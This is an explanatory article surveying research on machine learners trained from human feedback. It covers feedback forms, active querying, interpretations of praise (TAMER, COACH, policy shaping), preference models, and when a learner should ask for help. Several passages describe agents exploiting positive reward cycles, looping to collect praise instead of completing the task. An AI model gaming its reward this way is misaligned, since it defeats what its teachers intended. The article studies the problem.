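# Learning from human teachers: when an AI learner should ask for help and how it models feedback

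## Learners, teachers and questions

Learning from human teachers is a branch of machine learning in which a computer system learns a behaviour from people's demonstrations, instructions or judgements of its attempts. The system is the *learner*, and researchers call it an *agent* when it acts in an environment. The person is the *teacher*, also called a mentor, oracle, expert or overseer in some papers. Any signal from the teacher is *feedback*, and a request for feedback is a *query*. Engineers use these methods to train robots, vehicles and game-playing programs. Developers of language models, the systems behind chatbots, use them to train the models on people's judgements of the text they produce. A learner can practise continuously in a simulator, but a person can watch only a little of that practice and answer a limited number of questions. Much of the research therefore concerns how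 a learner can learn as much as possible from a small amount of human attention.

### A robot with a wet mop

*Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 141 papers, uses the example of a household robot that has to learn how the owners of its new home like things done. Suppose the robot is standing in the kitchen doorway with a wet mop, and the mop cupboard is on the far side of the living-room carpet. This situation is a *state*, which consists of whatever in the surroundings is relevant to the decision. Crossing the carpet and walking round it are two possible *actions*. An action leads, with some probability, to a new state, and it brings a *reward*, a number that measures how good the step was. A *policy* is the learner's rule for choosing an action in each state.

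In reinforcement learning, a learner searches, largely by trial and error, for a policy that collects as much reward as possible over time. The *value* of a state is the expected sum of the rewards that follow from it under a given policy. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) gives the standard definitions, in which a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 shrinks later rewards, so a reward t steps away is multiplied by γ^t. The value of an action is its own reward plus the discounted value of the state it leads to.

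Suppose that dripping on the carpet scores −10, each of the two steps of the detour scores −1, putting the mop away scores +5, and γ is 0.9. Crossing is then worth −10 + 0.9 × 5 = −5.5 and the detour is worth −1 − 0.9 + 0.81 × 5 = 2.15, so the robot should take the detour. If the carpet penalty is left out, crossing is worth 4.5 and the detour is still worth 2.15, so a robot that maximises the score as written will drip on the carpet every time.

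Omissions like this are hard to avoid. In *Active Reinforcement Learning*, Krueger, Evans and colleagues (2020) give the examples of driving in a busy city and holding a conversation. People judge both with broad concepts such as safety and enjoyment, and writing a reward by hand for an agent that lacks those concepts may take too much work to be practical. Metz and colleagues argue that in many real problems, defining a valid reward is as hard as solving the task, and that where the goal is a matter of taste, there may be no consistent reward to write down. The usual solution is to have a person judge the behaviour as it happens. The person then has to judge only the states the agent reaches, but even that can be expensive. In a clinical trial, for example, the reward is a patient's outcome, which takes costly medical tests to measure.

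### What a teacher can give

Feedback comes in several forms, and they differ in what they ask of the teacher as much as in what they tell the learner.

| Form | What the teacher supplies | What it costs the teacher | What the learner gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | A performance of the whole task | Skill at the task, and time for every step | A good action for each state on the teacher's route, and nothing about states the teacher avoids |
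| Action advice | The right action in one state | Knowledge of the task, and some thought about what would follow | One good action at a point of difficulty |
| Rating | A score, or a thumb up or down | Attention; the teacher has to judge but not perform | How good one piece of behaviour was, on the teacher's own scale |
| Comparison | A choice between two pieces of behaviour | Watching both | Which is better, but not by how much |
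| Correction or veto | A better version of what the learner did, or a stop | Close watching; a correction also takes the skill to do better | What was wrong, and in the case of a correction a way to improve it |
| Answer in words | A rule, a reason or a preference | Little effort to speak, more to be precise | Possibly a rule for many states at once, if the learner interprets it correctly |

Demonstrations are the richest of these per minute of the task, and they are sometimes easy to collect. Zhang and colleagues describe a drone that learned to fly along forest trails using images from cameras on a hiker, each labelled with the direction the hiker was walking. But a demonstrator has to be able to do the task, while a trainer who gives ratings only needs to judge it accurately, much as a sports coach does. An earlier survey, *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*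 (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2019), makes this point about ratings and reports an experiment in which agents that learned from people's ratings ended up playing better than the people who had rated them.

A teacher who compares behaviours doesn't have to give them numerical scores. In the best-known design, the teacher watches two clips of one or two seconds each and picks the better one. The number of judgements can be as low as 1% of the number of actions the agent takes, but this understates the teacher's effort because each judgement requires watching two clips.

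A correction gives the learner an example, as a demonstration does, and also a comparison. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) defines a demonstration as behaviour that does not refer to any particular attempt by the learner. In a correction, the teacher starts from an imperfect attempt and provides a version they rank above it, for example by naming a better action or pushing a robot's arm into place.

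No form of feedback is best in every situation. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes several experiments on which form to use. In one, language taught complex concepts better than demonstrations did. Another suggests that instructions work better when the learner will act for a short time, and that descriptions of what is good or bad work better when it will act for longer. In a third, people usually preferred to re-rank the learner's suggestions when there were many possible actions, and to improve its attempt slightly when the task was complex. The best form may also change as the learner improves.

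Who starts the exchange also matters. An owner who volunteers "use the vacuum cleaner first" must notice the right moment to say it, which takes more attention than answering a question. Volunteered feedback is also a selective sample. Metz and colleagues note that an optional thumbs up or down on a chatbot's reply tends to mean the reply was very good or very bad, and that silence from someone who could have objected may count as agreement. When the learner asks a question, it chooses the subject, and may do so well or badly.

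### Choosing which examples to label

Research on that choice began with simpler tasks than running a household. In supervised learning, a program learns to label examples (as spam or not spam, say) from a set that people have already labelled. *Active learning* lets the program choose which examples the teacher labels, to save the teacher's time. *Active Learning Literature Survey* (Settles, 2009) reports that marking the words in a speech recording can take ten times as long as the recording itself, and marking the individual sounds can take 400 times as long, or nearly seven hours for one minute of speech.

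The simplest strategy is uncertainty sampling, in which the learner asks about the example whose label the current model predicts with the least confidence. Settles illustrates it with 400 points from two overlapping clusters. A classifier trained on 30 random labels got 70% of the rest right. With 30 labels chosen by uncertainty, most of them near the border between the clusters, it got 90%. On a real task, telling baseball posts from hockey posts, accuracy after 30 labels was 81% with uncertainty sampling and 73% with random labels.

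The gain is far larger in an idealised case where points lie along a line and are labelled 0 up to some unknown threshold and 1 beyond it. A learner given labels for randomly chosen points needs on the order of 1/ε of them to bring its error rate down to ε. A learner that chooses its own points can ask about the middle one, discard half the line, and repeat, which takes about log₂(1/ε) questions. For an error rate of one in a thousand, it needs about ten labels instead of roughly a thousand.

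Real data are noisier, and Settles cautions that the least certain example may be an outlier unlike the others, so its label helps little. In some experiments active learning needed more labels than random choice did, and publication bias may partly explain the favourable results. A set of labels chosen to suit one model may also work poorly for training its successor. The person answering a question must be able to understand it. When one team let a neural network generate images of handwritten characters to ask about, many were hybrids that no reader could recognise.

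### What changes when the learner acts

Unlike a classifier's examples, an agent's change as it learns, because its actions determine which states it meets next. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) addressed the problem this causes for behavioural cloning, which trains a policy to copy demonstrations as if they were ordinary labelled examples. One mistake can take the policy to a state that no demonstration covers, where further mistakes are more likely. If the policy errs with probability ε in the states the teacher visits, its extra cost over T steps can grow as fast as T²ε. When ε is 0.001 and T is 100, a classifier would make 0.1 mistakes on average over 100 separate examples, while the corresponding bound for the agent is 10.

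DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation") has the teacher label the states that the learner reaches. The first policy trains on the teacher's own runs. In each later round, the current policy acts, the teacher supplies the action they would have taken in every state it reached, and a new policy trains on all the data so far. If the resulting policy errs at rate ε in the states it visits, its total penalty over T steps exceeds the teacher's by at most uTε, where u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the penalty when the teacher acts from then on. If the teacher could recover from a mistake within a few steps, u is small and the extra penalty grows only in proportion to T. DAgger beat earlier methods at steering in a kart-racing game, with a human teacher, and at playing Super Mario Bros., with a planning program as the teacher.

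How much of this advantage comes from asking is now less clear. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, traced part of the problem to the way earlier work trained and analysed the copy. If the teacher always acts the same way in the same state, plain copying trained with a different objective, the logarithmic loss, also has a shortfall proportional to T, and no interactive method can do better without further assumptions. In their tests on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the copy's shortfall did not grow with the length of the task when reward was put on a common scale. However, the theorem assumes that the learner has access to a policy that exactly matches the teacher's, and if the teacher's choices vary, the shortfall can again grow with T². Foster and colleagues expect interaction to help in practice, for reasons the theory is still too coarse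 to capture. Compounding error remains a good reason to look at the states a learner reaches, but it no longer proves that the learner has to query the teacher there.

Acting also changes how useful an answer is. A classifier benefits from almost any label that makes it more accurate, but an agent benefits only if the answer leads it to act better. Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues (2021), in *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a robot that fetches food for a person whose tastes it has not learned. It has four moves, and the items are a cherry, a pear, an apple and some corn. Only two routes could be best. Both pick up the cherry and neither picks up the pear, so the person's opinion of those two cannot affect the decision. The robot needs to ask only about the apple and the corn, whereas a learner that had to score every item accurately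 would ask about all four. Krueger and colleagues make the same point about states that every policy passes through, such as the opening position in chess. However uncertain the reward of such a state is, learning it cannot change which policy is best.

Uncertainty is still a convenient way to choose questions. In *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the agent finishes an episode, then requests feedback only on the state-action pairs it was least certain about. It therefore asks only about situations that occurred, but this method alone does not show that an answer would change the policy.

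Finally, the mistakes an agent makes while learning count. A spam filter can misjudge stored messages in training without anyone losing mail, but a robot that learns in a living room can break vases. Researchers measure the accumulated loss as *regret*, the amount by which the learner did worse than a reference policy, such as the best one or the teacher's. Krueger and colleagues study agents that can see a reward only by accepting a deduction from their total. A bad outcome lowers that total whether or not the agent chose to see the reward.

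### Three questions, and two reasons to ask

The rest of the subject turns on three questions, all of which already arise with the mop.

- *What does a signal mean?* An owner who says "good" as the robot puts the mop away may be praising the detour, the tidy finish or the improvement on yesterday. Each reading leads to a different policy.
- *When should the learner ask for one?* The robot could stop at every doorway, and its owner would soon switch it off. It could also never stop, and learn about the carpet from the stain.
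- *When may a prediction replace the answer?* After a few hundred ratings, a *feedback model* can estimate what the owner would have said about the next action, and training can continue on those estimates while the owner is at work. If the model is wrong about carpets, the robot will now practise the error.

The second question has two parts, because a learner can ask in order to learn or in order to be safe now. A query made for learning improves later decisions, so its value depends on how many of those remain. In the simplest setting that Krueger and colleagues analyse, a repeated choice among a few options with unknown rewards, the best strategy is to query for a while and then stop for good. This is because an agent that declines to ask faces the next round with the same information and less time to use anything new it might learn. A query made for learning can also come after the agent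 has acted. In DAgger, the teacher labels what the policy has already done, and in a racing game a crash is harmless and even useful, since it shows which states need labels.

A learner that asks a question for safety has to ask before it acts, because the answer is meant to guide that action. A robot about to pour an unfamiliar cleaner on a wooden table has as much reason to check on its last day in the house as on its first, even though after the last day it won't need the answer again. The closest working example in the 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues is a scheme in which a person watches an agent train and blocks catastrophic actions. This serves both safety and learning, since each block prevents an accident and provides an example for a classifier that learns to do the blocking.

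The same rule for asking may not both improve a learner's later decisions and prevent harm. A learner that asks only to improve later decisions will ignore a one-off hazard, even one that could ruin the table, and it may even seek out strange situations because answers there are the most informative. If it asks only when harm is possible, it will never find out which shelf the books belong on.

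## What a teacher's feedback means

Suppose the household robot carries its wet mop around the carpet, and its owner presses a button marked "good". The learner receives a number, say +1, and must use it to change its policy. Researchers have built learners that treat this number as a reward to add to a running total, a rating of how well the action will turn out, a comparison with what the robot usually does, or evidence about which action is correct. After a single press, all four interpretations make the robot more likely to take the detour, but they lead to different behaviour over a long session in which the owner praises some steps, ignores others and gradually stops pressing.

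### Praise as a reward

The most direct reading treats the press as the reward in reinforcement learning. If f is the teacher's feedback at each step, the learner looks for the policy with the highest expected total f₀ + γf₁ + γ²f₂ + …, using any standard algorithm. Zhang and colleagues describe a system that counted a press as +0.5 or −0.5 and silence as 0. It learned useful policies from a consistent trainer, and worse ones as the trainer became less consistent.

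Even a consistent teacher can mislead this learner. Suppose the robot is two steps from the mop cupboard, and the owner gives +1 for each step towards it and nothing for a step away. With γ at 0.9, walking straight there earns 1 + 0.9 = 1.9, and then the task is over. Alternately stepping forward and back forever earns 1 + 0.9² + 0.9⁴ + …, or about 5.3. A robot that maximises its total will therefore keep stepping back and forth and never put the mop away. The owner could prevent this by deducting more than 0.71 for each step back, or by rewarding the robot only when it puts the mop away.

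The trap depends on the task ending. If the owner kept giving +1 per step after the mop was put away, staying on course would be worth 10 and shuttling still only 5.3. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (Shah, Halpern and colleagues, 2021) uses an endless sum like this to argue that Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, can learn from plain right-or-wrong signals, because every wrong action removes a term from the sum. When reaching the goal ends the task, a learner that does everything right also loses the later terms.

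Researchers call such a loop a positive reward cycle, and people readily create them. Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019), in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, asked 39 participants to help train virtual dogs to follow a path to a house and keep out of the garden. Each participant watched 24 dogs take one step each and responded on a scale from a mild shock (−1) to a few treats (+1). The responses of 36 participants contained at least one loop that a treat-seeking dog would exploit. One such loop, up the path and back through the flowerbeds, had an average total reward of +1.20 per lap. The results were similar when participants could give only physical responses, such as a rub or a tap (36 of 40 people), or only verbal ones (35 of 40).

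These participants rated isolated steps and never saw a dog run in circles. In later experiments the dogs did learn from the feedback, but people still used rewards and punishments mainly as signals. People signalled different things, so a learner that treats praise as a signal still has to work out what it refers to. In the first experiment, one group of 15 participants marked each step as correct or incorrect. Another group of 16 judged the square the dog walked onto, and rewarded any step onto the path, even one in the wrong direction.

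Knox and Stone (2012), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, found that 45 of 46 trainers in earlier training records had given more positive than negative reward overall. A learner can exploit this by repeating a loop of actions to keep collecting reward. Knox and Stone took 19 models of trainers' reward from a task in which a car rocks back and forth to climb a hill, and had a learner maximise the predicted reward with different discount factors. With no discounting (γ = 1), the learner got the worst possible score with all 19 models, and at γ = 0.99 it did so with 18. The learners that failed in this way collected more predicted reward than those that reached the top. The trainers had originally taught an agent that considered only the immediate reward, and Knox and Stone suspect that this shaped the trainers' feedback.

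### Praise as a rating of what will follow

A learner that considers only the next rating cannot fall into the loop, because stepping back never scores better than stepping forward. TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), which Knox and Stone developed in the late 2000s, is such a learner. It assumes that the teacher rates action a in state s using a function H(s, a), and it fits an estimate Ĥ by minimizing the squared error (Ĥ(s, a) − h)² over all the ratings h received so far. It then picks the action with the highest Ĥ. It does not sum over future steps because it assumes that the teacher has already considered the consequences and that the rating represents the action's long-run worth.

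This turns reinforcement learning into supervised learning, which is easier. However, Ĥ can encode a policy but not the goal behind it. If someone leaves a box on the usual route to the cupboard, a learner that knew the goal could plan a way round it, but a TAMER agent has only its ratings of individual steps.

The early versions needed a short list of hand-picked features to describe each state. *Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) replaced that list with a neural network that takes in the screen of the Atari game Bowling. It first trained the image-processing layers to compress and reconstruct game frames without human input, so the trainer's feedback had to adjust only the later layers. After 15 minutes of feedback, the agent bowled better than people did. Deep reinforcement learning methods of the time, trained for days on the game's score, scored between 35 and 70 points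 out of 270.

### Praise as better than usual

TAMER assumes that H is fixed, so the same action in the same state should always get the same rating. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) tested this with another virtual dog in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*. They recruited people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to teach the dog to reach a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing green ones. The instructions told each participant that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at this, and showed an example. A bad dog walked straight through the green squares, an alright dog avoided them but took a roundabout route, and a good dog took the shortest permitted route. After every step, the participant set a slider from −50 to 50, with labels for a shock, a scolding, praise and treats, and "do nothing" at zero.

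Each dog followed a script. It behaved as described for two rounds, and in the third round every dog took the "alright" route. Participants in all three groups therefore rated the same first step from the same square.

| Dog's behaviour in the first two rounds | Mean feedback on the step | Median | Sign expected if people rate improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 | 24 | Positive |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 | Zero |
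| Good | −10.8 | −18 | Negative |

The group with the bad dog differed significantly from each of the other two groups, which did not differ significantly from each other. This result refutes the assumption that feedback depends only on the state and the action, because no fixed function H(s, a) can fit both praise and punishment for the same step. It is equally strong evidence against treating feedback as a fixed reward.

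MacGlashan and colleagues proposed that people rate something close to the *advantage*, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), where Q(s, a) is the value of the action and V(s) is the value of the state, both under the current policy. In the carpet example, the detour was worth 2.15 and crossing −5.5. If the robot crosses nine times in ten, V is about −4.7 and the detour's advantage is 6.9. Once it takes the detour nine times in ten, V rises to 1.4 and the advantage falls to 0.8. When it never crosses, the detour's advantage is zero, so an owner who rates by advantage has no reason to press the button.

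The dog experiment only partly supports this. If people rated only advantage, an alright step from an alright dog should have received a zero, but it received the lowest mean rating of the three. Participants may also have compared the dog's behaviour with the shortest route, which they had been asked to teach. The experiment shows that the learner's past behaviour affects the rating, but not exactly how.

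MacGlashan and colleagues built a learning algorithm on this idea, called COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans). Many reinforcement learning programs train a second model, the critic, to estimate the advantage of each action. In COACH, a person's feedback replaces the critic's estimate. Each piece of feedback f changes the policy's parameters θ by αf∇log π(a|s), where α is a step size and π(a|s) is the policy's probability of taking action a in state s. Positive feedback makes the action more likely, negative feedback makes it less likely, and zero leaves the policy unchanged.

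MacGlashan and colleagues compared the two methods on a small wheeled robot with a camera, which had to learn five behaviours involving a ball and a cylinder. COACH learned each in under two minutes. TAMER learned the simple ones but tended to forget them. In one test, the trainer used many rapid presses to teach the TAMER robot to stay still when it saw the ball and to move forward when it saw only the cylinder. When both were in view, the robot correctly stayed still, but after the trainer rewarded it with a single press, it drove forward. One press counted as a lower rating than the earlier burst, so the estimate for staying still fell below the estimate for moving. Under COACH, any positive press would have made staying still more likely. But the only trainer was one of the researchers, who deliberately gave less praise as the robot improved, and this suits COACH.

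Shah and colleagues later proved that a variant of COACH that multiplies feedback by γ^t converges whether the feedback is a reward, a right-or-wrong signal or an advantage, as long as the teacher uses the same type throughout.

### Praise as evidence

A different approach gives up on the size of the number and asks only how likely the action is to be right. In *policy shaping*, which Griffith and colleagues introduced in 2013, the learner counts approvals minus disapprovals for each action in each state. If that difference is Δ and the teacher judges correctly with probability C, then by the formula Zhang and colleagues give, the action is right with probability

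C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ).

If a teacher is right 80% of the time, one net approval makes it 80% likely that the action is correct, two make it 94% likely, and three make it 0.512 / (0.512 + 0.008) = 98.5% likely. If the teacher is guessing (C = 0.5), the probability stays at 50% however much feedback they give. Praise makes the learner more confident but doesn't count as reward, so the learner gains nothing by seeking more of it.

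The learner can combine the teacher's feedback with its own trials by multiplying the probabilities each gives for an action, then rescaling the results to sum to 100%. Suppose that, from its own trials, the learner gives crossing the carpet a probability of 60% and the detour 40%. Three net approvals of the detour, with no feedback on crossing, raise the detour's probability to 57%. If the owner has also disapproved of crossing three times, it rises to 98%.

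The formula assumes that errors in the teacher's judgements are independent. An owner who has misunderstood where the mop belongs will make the same error every time, so three presses will produce 98.5% confidence in a wrong action. Policy shaping also assumes that praise for an action does not depend on the learner's habits, which the dog experiment contradicts.

### Which action was it for?

So far, each press has been paired with a state and an action, but a real trainer presses some time after the action being judged. MacGlashan and colleagues give a typical delay of 0.2 to 0.8 seconds. Their robot chose an action every 33 milliseconds, so it chose 6 to 24 more actions before each press.

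COACH deals with this in two steps. It first shifts each button press back by a fixed number of decisions, here six, or about 0.2 seconds. It then spreads the credit over earlier decisions with an *eligibility trace*, a running record that is multiplied by a factor λ at each decision, so an action k decisions further back gets λ^k of the credit. With λ at 0.95, credit halves in under half a second. The trainer also had a stronger button, worth +4, with λ at 0.9999, so its credit took nearly four minutes to halve. This let the trainer use a technique from animal training. After teaching the robot to follow the ball, the trainer used the ball to lead it to the cylinder, then pressed +4 to credit the entire approach. The robot afterwards went to the cylinder without the ball.

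Deep TAMER instead treats the delay as uncertain. It assumes that a press is equally likely to refer to any moment between 0.2 and 4 seconds earlier, and weights each state and action by its share of that window. An action that lasted half a second within the window gets a weight of 0.5/3.8, or about 0.13, and one that began a tenth of a second before the press gets a weight of zero. One press therefore provides many low-weight examples, which the learner stores and trains on repeatedly.

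Reusing old feedback is harder to justify if praise means "better than usual", because the agent's usual behaviour has changed since the feedback was given. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (Arumugam, Lee and colleagues, 2019) extended COACH to neural networks and trained agents in Minecraft in 10 to 15 minutes. This version replays stored stretches of behaviour that end in feedback from the teacher, and reweights each action by how much more or less likely the agent has since become to take it. This corrects for the change in how often the agent takes the action, but the rating still compares the action with the agent's old behaviour.

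### What silence means

Teachers don't respond to most steps. COACH doesn't update when the teacher is silent, although a later press can still apply to that step through the trace. TAMER treats silence as a missing rating and keeps using its estimate. A learner that adds up rewards counts silence as zero, so stepping back carried no penalty in the cupboard example.

In earlier TAMER studies, people gave a lot of feedback at first and very little later, according to *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues, 2020). The advantage reading predicts this decline for a learner that has improved, but a tired teacher would also give less feedback. To look for another signal in people's faces, Li and colleagues filmed 561 science museum visitors as they used key presses to train an agent to play a version of Super Mario. In a later simulation, an agent could learn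 from feedback predicted from the faces alone. Predictions were more accurate for visitors who had been told that their expressions would count, because they exaggerated them.

Zhang and colleagues report that some teachers mostly reward correct actions and ignore wrong ones, others mostly punish, and some hardly respond. Suppose an action has an even chance of being right. If the teacher praises 80% of correct actions and ignores all wrong ones, silence lowers that chance to 17%. If the teacher instead punishes 80% of wrong actions and ignores all correct ones, silence raises it to 83%. Loftin and colleagues designed an algorithm that draws conclusions from missing feedback, and according to Li and colleagues it learned faster than algorithms that treated feedback as a numerical reward. Designers can also tell teachers how the agent will interpret silence. In one experiment that Zhang and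 colleagues describe, trainers were told that the agent would take their silence as either approval or disapproval, and the agent had to interpret it accordingly to do well.

### Comparisons and the noisily rational teacher

A teacher who chooses between two clips avoids some of these difficulties, since there is no scale to drift and no delay to guess. The learner still needs a rule that connects the choice to a score. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives the probability that a person prefers clip 1 to clip 2 as

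P(1 over 2) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)),

where r₁ and r₂ are the clips' scores. Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 2 gives 88%. The learner adjusts its scores until the choices the person made are as probable as possible, and this is also how developers train reward models for chatbots on a large scale. A near-tie produces frequent disagreement and a wide gap almost none, so the rate of inconsistency tells the learner how far apart two clips are.

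Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, showed that the same rule covers much more than comparisons. They treat any human signal as a choice c from a set of options C, which the person makes with probability

P(c) = e^(β·r(ψ(c))) / Σ e^(β·r(ψ(c′))),

where the sum runs over every option c′ in C. The function ψ translates each option into robot behaviour, and r scores that behaviour. The number β measures how reliably the person picks the best option: at zero they choose at random, and as it grows they approach perfection. With two clips as the options and β = 1, this is the Bradley-Terry model. This noisily rational teacher is a common assumption in psychology and economics as well. Jeon and colleagues derive it as the least committal model of a person whose choices come, on average, within a fixed distance of the best.

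The learner uses the model to infer the score from the owner's choice. Suppose it thinks the owner is equally likely to mind or not mind drips on the carpet. If the owner minds, the detour scores 2.15 and crossing scores −5.5. If not, the detour still scores 2.15, but crossing scores 4.5. The owner compares the two and picks the detour. With β = 1, this choice raises the probability that the owner minds from 50% to 92%. With β = 0.2, which represents a more careless judge, the probability rises only to 68%.

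The main task in interpreting feedback is to identify the options the person was choosing between. Someone who switches a robot off could have left it running, so the learner compares stopping at that point with whatever it was about to do. Someone who says "do not go into the water" could have said "stay where you are", so standing still is probably not what they want. An untrodden carpet in a busy house suggests that people have chosen to walk round it. When the person presses a button to give feedback, Jeon and colleagues take "good" to refer to what the robot did and "bad" to what the person had expected it to do instead. The probability of "good" then depends on how much better or worse the robot's behaviour was than the expected behaviour, so praise is relative, as it was in the dog experiment.

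The learner usually has to guess which options the teacher was choosing between. For example, if a robot's owner doesn't stop it because they are in another room, a robot that assumes they chose to leave it alone will mistake their absence for approval.

### What people compare

The score of a clip needs a definition too. Most work takes it to be the sum of the rewards within the clip. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that people judge how good the decisions were. They score each clip by its regret relative to optimal behaviour. Where actions have predictable results, this is

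regret = V*(start) − (sum of rewards in the clip + V*(end)),

where V* is the value of a state for a learner that acts optimally from then on. The probability of preferring clip 1 is again the logistic function above, applied to regret₂ − regret₁.

One example compares two clips of a fast car near a brick wall. In the first, the car heads for the wall, and the clip stops just before the crash. In the second, the car starts out on course for a crash but escapes with a scrape. If the scrape has a reward of −1 and the crash −50, the first clip's rewards add up to 0 and the second's to −1, so the summed-reward model predicts that a person will choose the first clip 73% of the time. However, the first clip has a regret of 0 − (0 − 50) = 50, while the second has a regret of zero because the car did the best it could. The regret model therefore predicts that a person will almost certainly choose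 the second clip, and most readers will agree with that choice.

The definition also affects what a learner can find out. If a learner loses 1 point for every step until it reaches a goal, it should hurry. If 2 is added to every reward, it gains 1 point per step and should stay away from the goal forever. Under the summed-reward model, this change raises the totals of two equally long clips by the same amount, so the preferences between them stay the same and the learner can't distinguish the two cases. This is another way a positive reward cycle can arise. Chance causes a similar problem. A coin toss that loses 10 or wins 11 is worth taking, while one that loses 10 or wins 9 is not. A person who always prefers the better outcome ranks winning above not playing, and not playing above losing, in both cases, so the learner can't infer from these preferences which toss to take. Knox and colleagues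 proved that preferences based on regret, given enough of them, always identify the best policies.

They then compared the models on 1,812 preferences from 50 people recruited online. Participants learned to drive a delivery van around a grid, with the rewards explained as dollars gained or lost, and then judged pairs of short clips. The average prediction error (log loss) on choices held back for testing was 0.69 for a coin toss, 0.62 for summed reward and 0.57 for regret. These errors correspond to giving a person's actual choice a probability of roughly 50%, 54% and 57%. The regret model fits better, but it leaves much of what people chose unexplained. With plenty of data, both models led to nearly optimal driving, and with less data the regret model did so more often. The task had no randomness, so it could not show whether people would rate a foolish gamble poorly even if it paid off.

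If people do judge by regret, a learner that assumes they judge by summed rewards will learn something other than the reward. A follow-up paper, *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023), identifies what it learns as the optimal advantage, the value of an action minus the value of the best one available. This is zero for the best action and negative for the rest, so a learner that picks the action with the highest score, as TAMER does, would still act correctly. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either decisions or outcomes, and that training or interface design can influence which they do. If so, the meaning of a person's answer would depend partly on how the designer asked the question.

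## How a learner detects that it needs help

A learner that interprets every answer correctly still has to notice when it needs one. A household robot that has only worked on tiled floors can estimate how much harm dripping on a carpet will do, and its estimate will look just like one based on long experience. Some researchers have defined exactly what it would take for a learner to know what it knows. Others have looked for signals that take little compute and tend to accompany ignorance.

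### A strict definition of knowing

Li, Littman and Walsh (2008), in *Knows What It Knows*, set out a standard called KWIK, after the paper's title. The learner receives a series of inputs, which an adversary may choose. For each one it must either predict the output or reply "I don't know", and after that reply it observes the output, possibly with noise. A KWIK learner meets two conditions:

- With probability at least 1 − δ, every prediction it makes in the whole run is within ε of the truth.
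- The number of "I don't know" replies never exceeds a fixed bound, which depends on ε, δ and the set of hypotheses the learner considers.

Without the first condition the learner could always guess, and without the second it could always decline.

When there are finitely many hypotheses and no noise, a simple method satisfies both. The learner keeps every hypothesis that fits what it has seen. If they all give the same prediction, it makes that prediction. Otherwise it replies "I don't know", and the answer eliminates at least one hypothesis. Suppose one of a bar's ten regulars starts a fight whenever he is there, unless one particular other regular is there to keep the peace. There are 10 × 9 = 90 possible pairs, so a learner predicting fights from the guest list replies "I don't know" at most 89 times. If it memorised the result for each group of guests separately, it might have to reply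 "I don't know" 1,024 times.

By this definition, a learner doesn't know an answer if the evidence leaves more than one possible. Li and colleagues give the example of an agent that can reach its goal by three paths. The cost of each stretch depends on its visible features and on three weights that the agent has to learn. The agent first takes the middle path, which costs 13. An ordinary learner fits weights to the costs it observed and estimates 14 for each of the other paths, so it always takes the middle path. A KWIK learner can work out that the bottom path must cost 14 under any weights that fit the same observations. But those observations don't determine the cost of one type of stretch on the top path, so the agent tries that path and finds that it costs only 12.

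This certainty can require many "I don't know" replies. Suppose a rule requires several yes-or-no conditions to hold together, and the learner must find out which of 40 candidate conditions matter. A learner that may guess "no" when unsure makes at most 41 mistakes, but a KWIK learner may need on the order of a million "I don't know" replies. Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum (2010), in *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions*, studied learners that may make some mistakes in exchange for fewer such replies. The guarantee also assumes that the correct rule is among the learner's hypotheses. If it isn't, the bound on replies still holds, but the predictions can be wrong.

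### Signals that stand in for not knowing

Nobody can list every neural network that fits an agent's experience, so practical learners use substitutes for that list. The choice of substitute matters because it affects when the learner asks for help. Torrey and Taylor found in *Teaching on a Budget* that the same amount of advice can have different effects on learning depending on when the learner gets it.

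In *On integrating apprentice learning and reinforcement learning*, Clouse (1996) proposed a learner that asks for help when its estimates of the action values are close together. In *Interactive Teaching Strategies for Agent Training* (2016), Amir, Kamar and colleagues compared this rule with others in Pac-Man, using a fully trained program as the teacher. One learner asked when the gap between the best and worst values was below 30 points. Another asked when the gap was above 50, since a wrong move can then do a lot of harm. Used alone, both rules helped, and neither was significantly better.

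The two rules gave different results when the learner could only call for attention and the teacher then decided whether to give some of its limited advice. Calling when the gap between the values of the learner's available moves was large led to scores as high as having the teacher watch every move, and the teacher looked at 64,711 positions instead of 72,382. Calling when the values were close did worse than calling at random. Amir and colleagues explain that close values can mean that no available move does much harm.

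**Distance from familiar situations.** A learner can also describe each situation as a list of features and ask for help when the current one is far from any it has met before. In the same Pac-Man experiment, this rule also did worse than asking at random, because unfamiliar positions were often unimportant. Amir and colleagues expect both rules to be more useful where mistakes are easy to reverse, as in mapping new territory.

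*Student-Initiated Action Advising via Advice Novelty* (2020) instead has the learner ask for help in situations unlike those it has already received advice about. It measures this novelty separately from the model that chooses actions, because that model may take a while to learn from stored advice. If the model's own uncertainty triggered the questions, the learner might ask the same thing again in the meantime.

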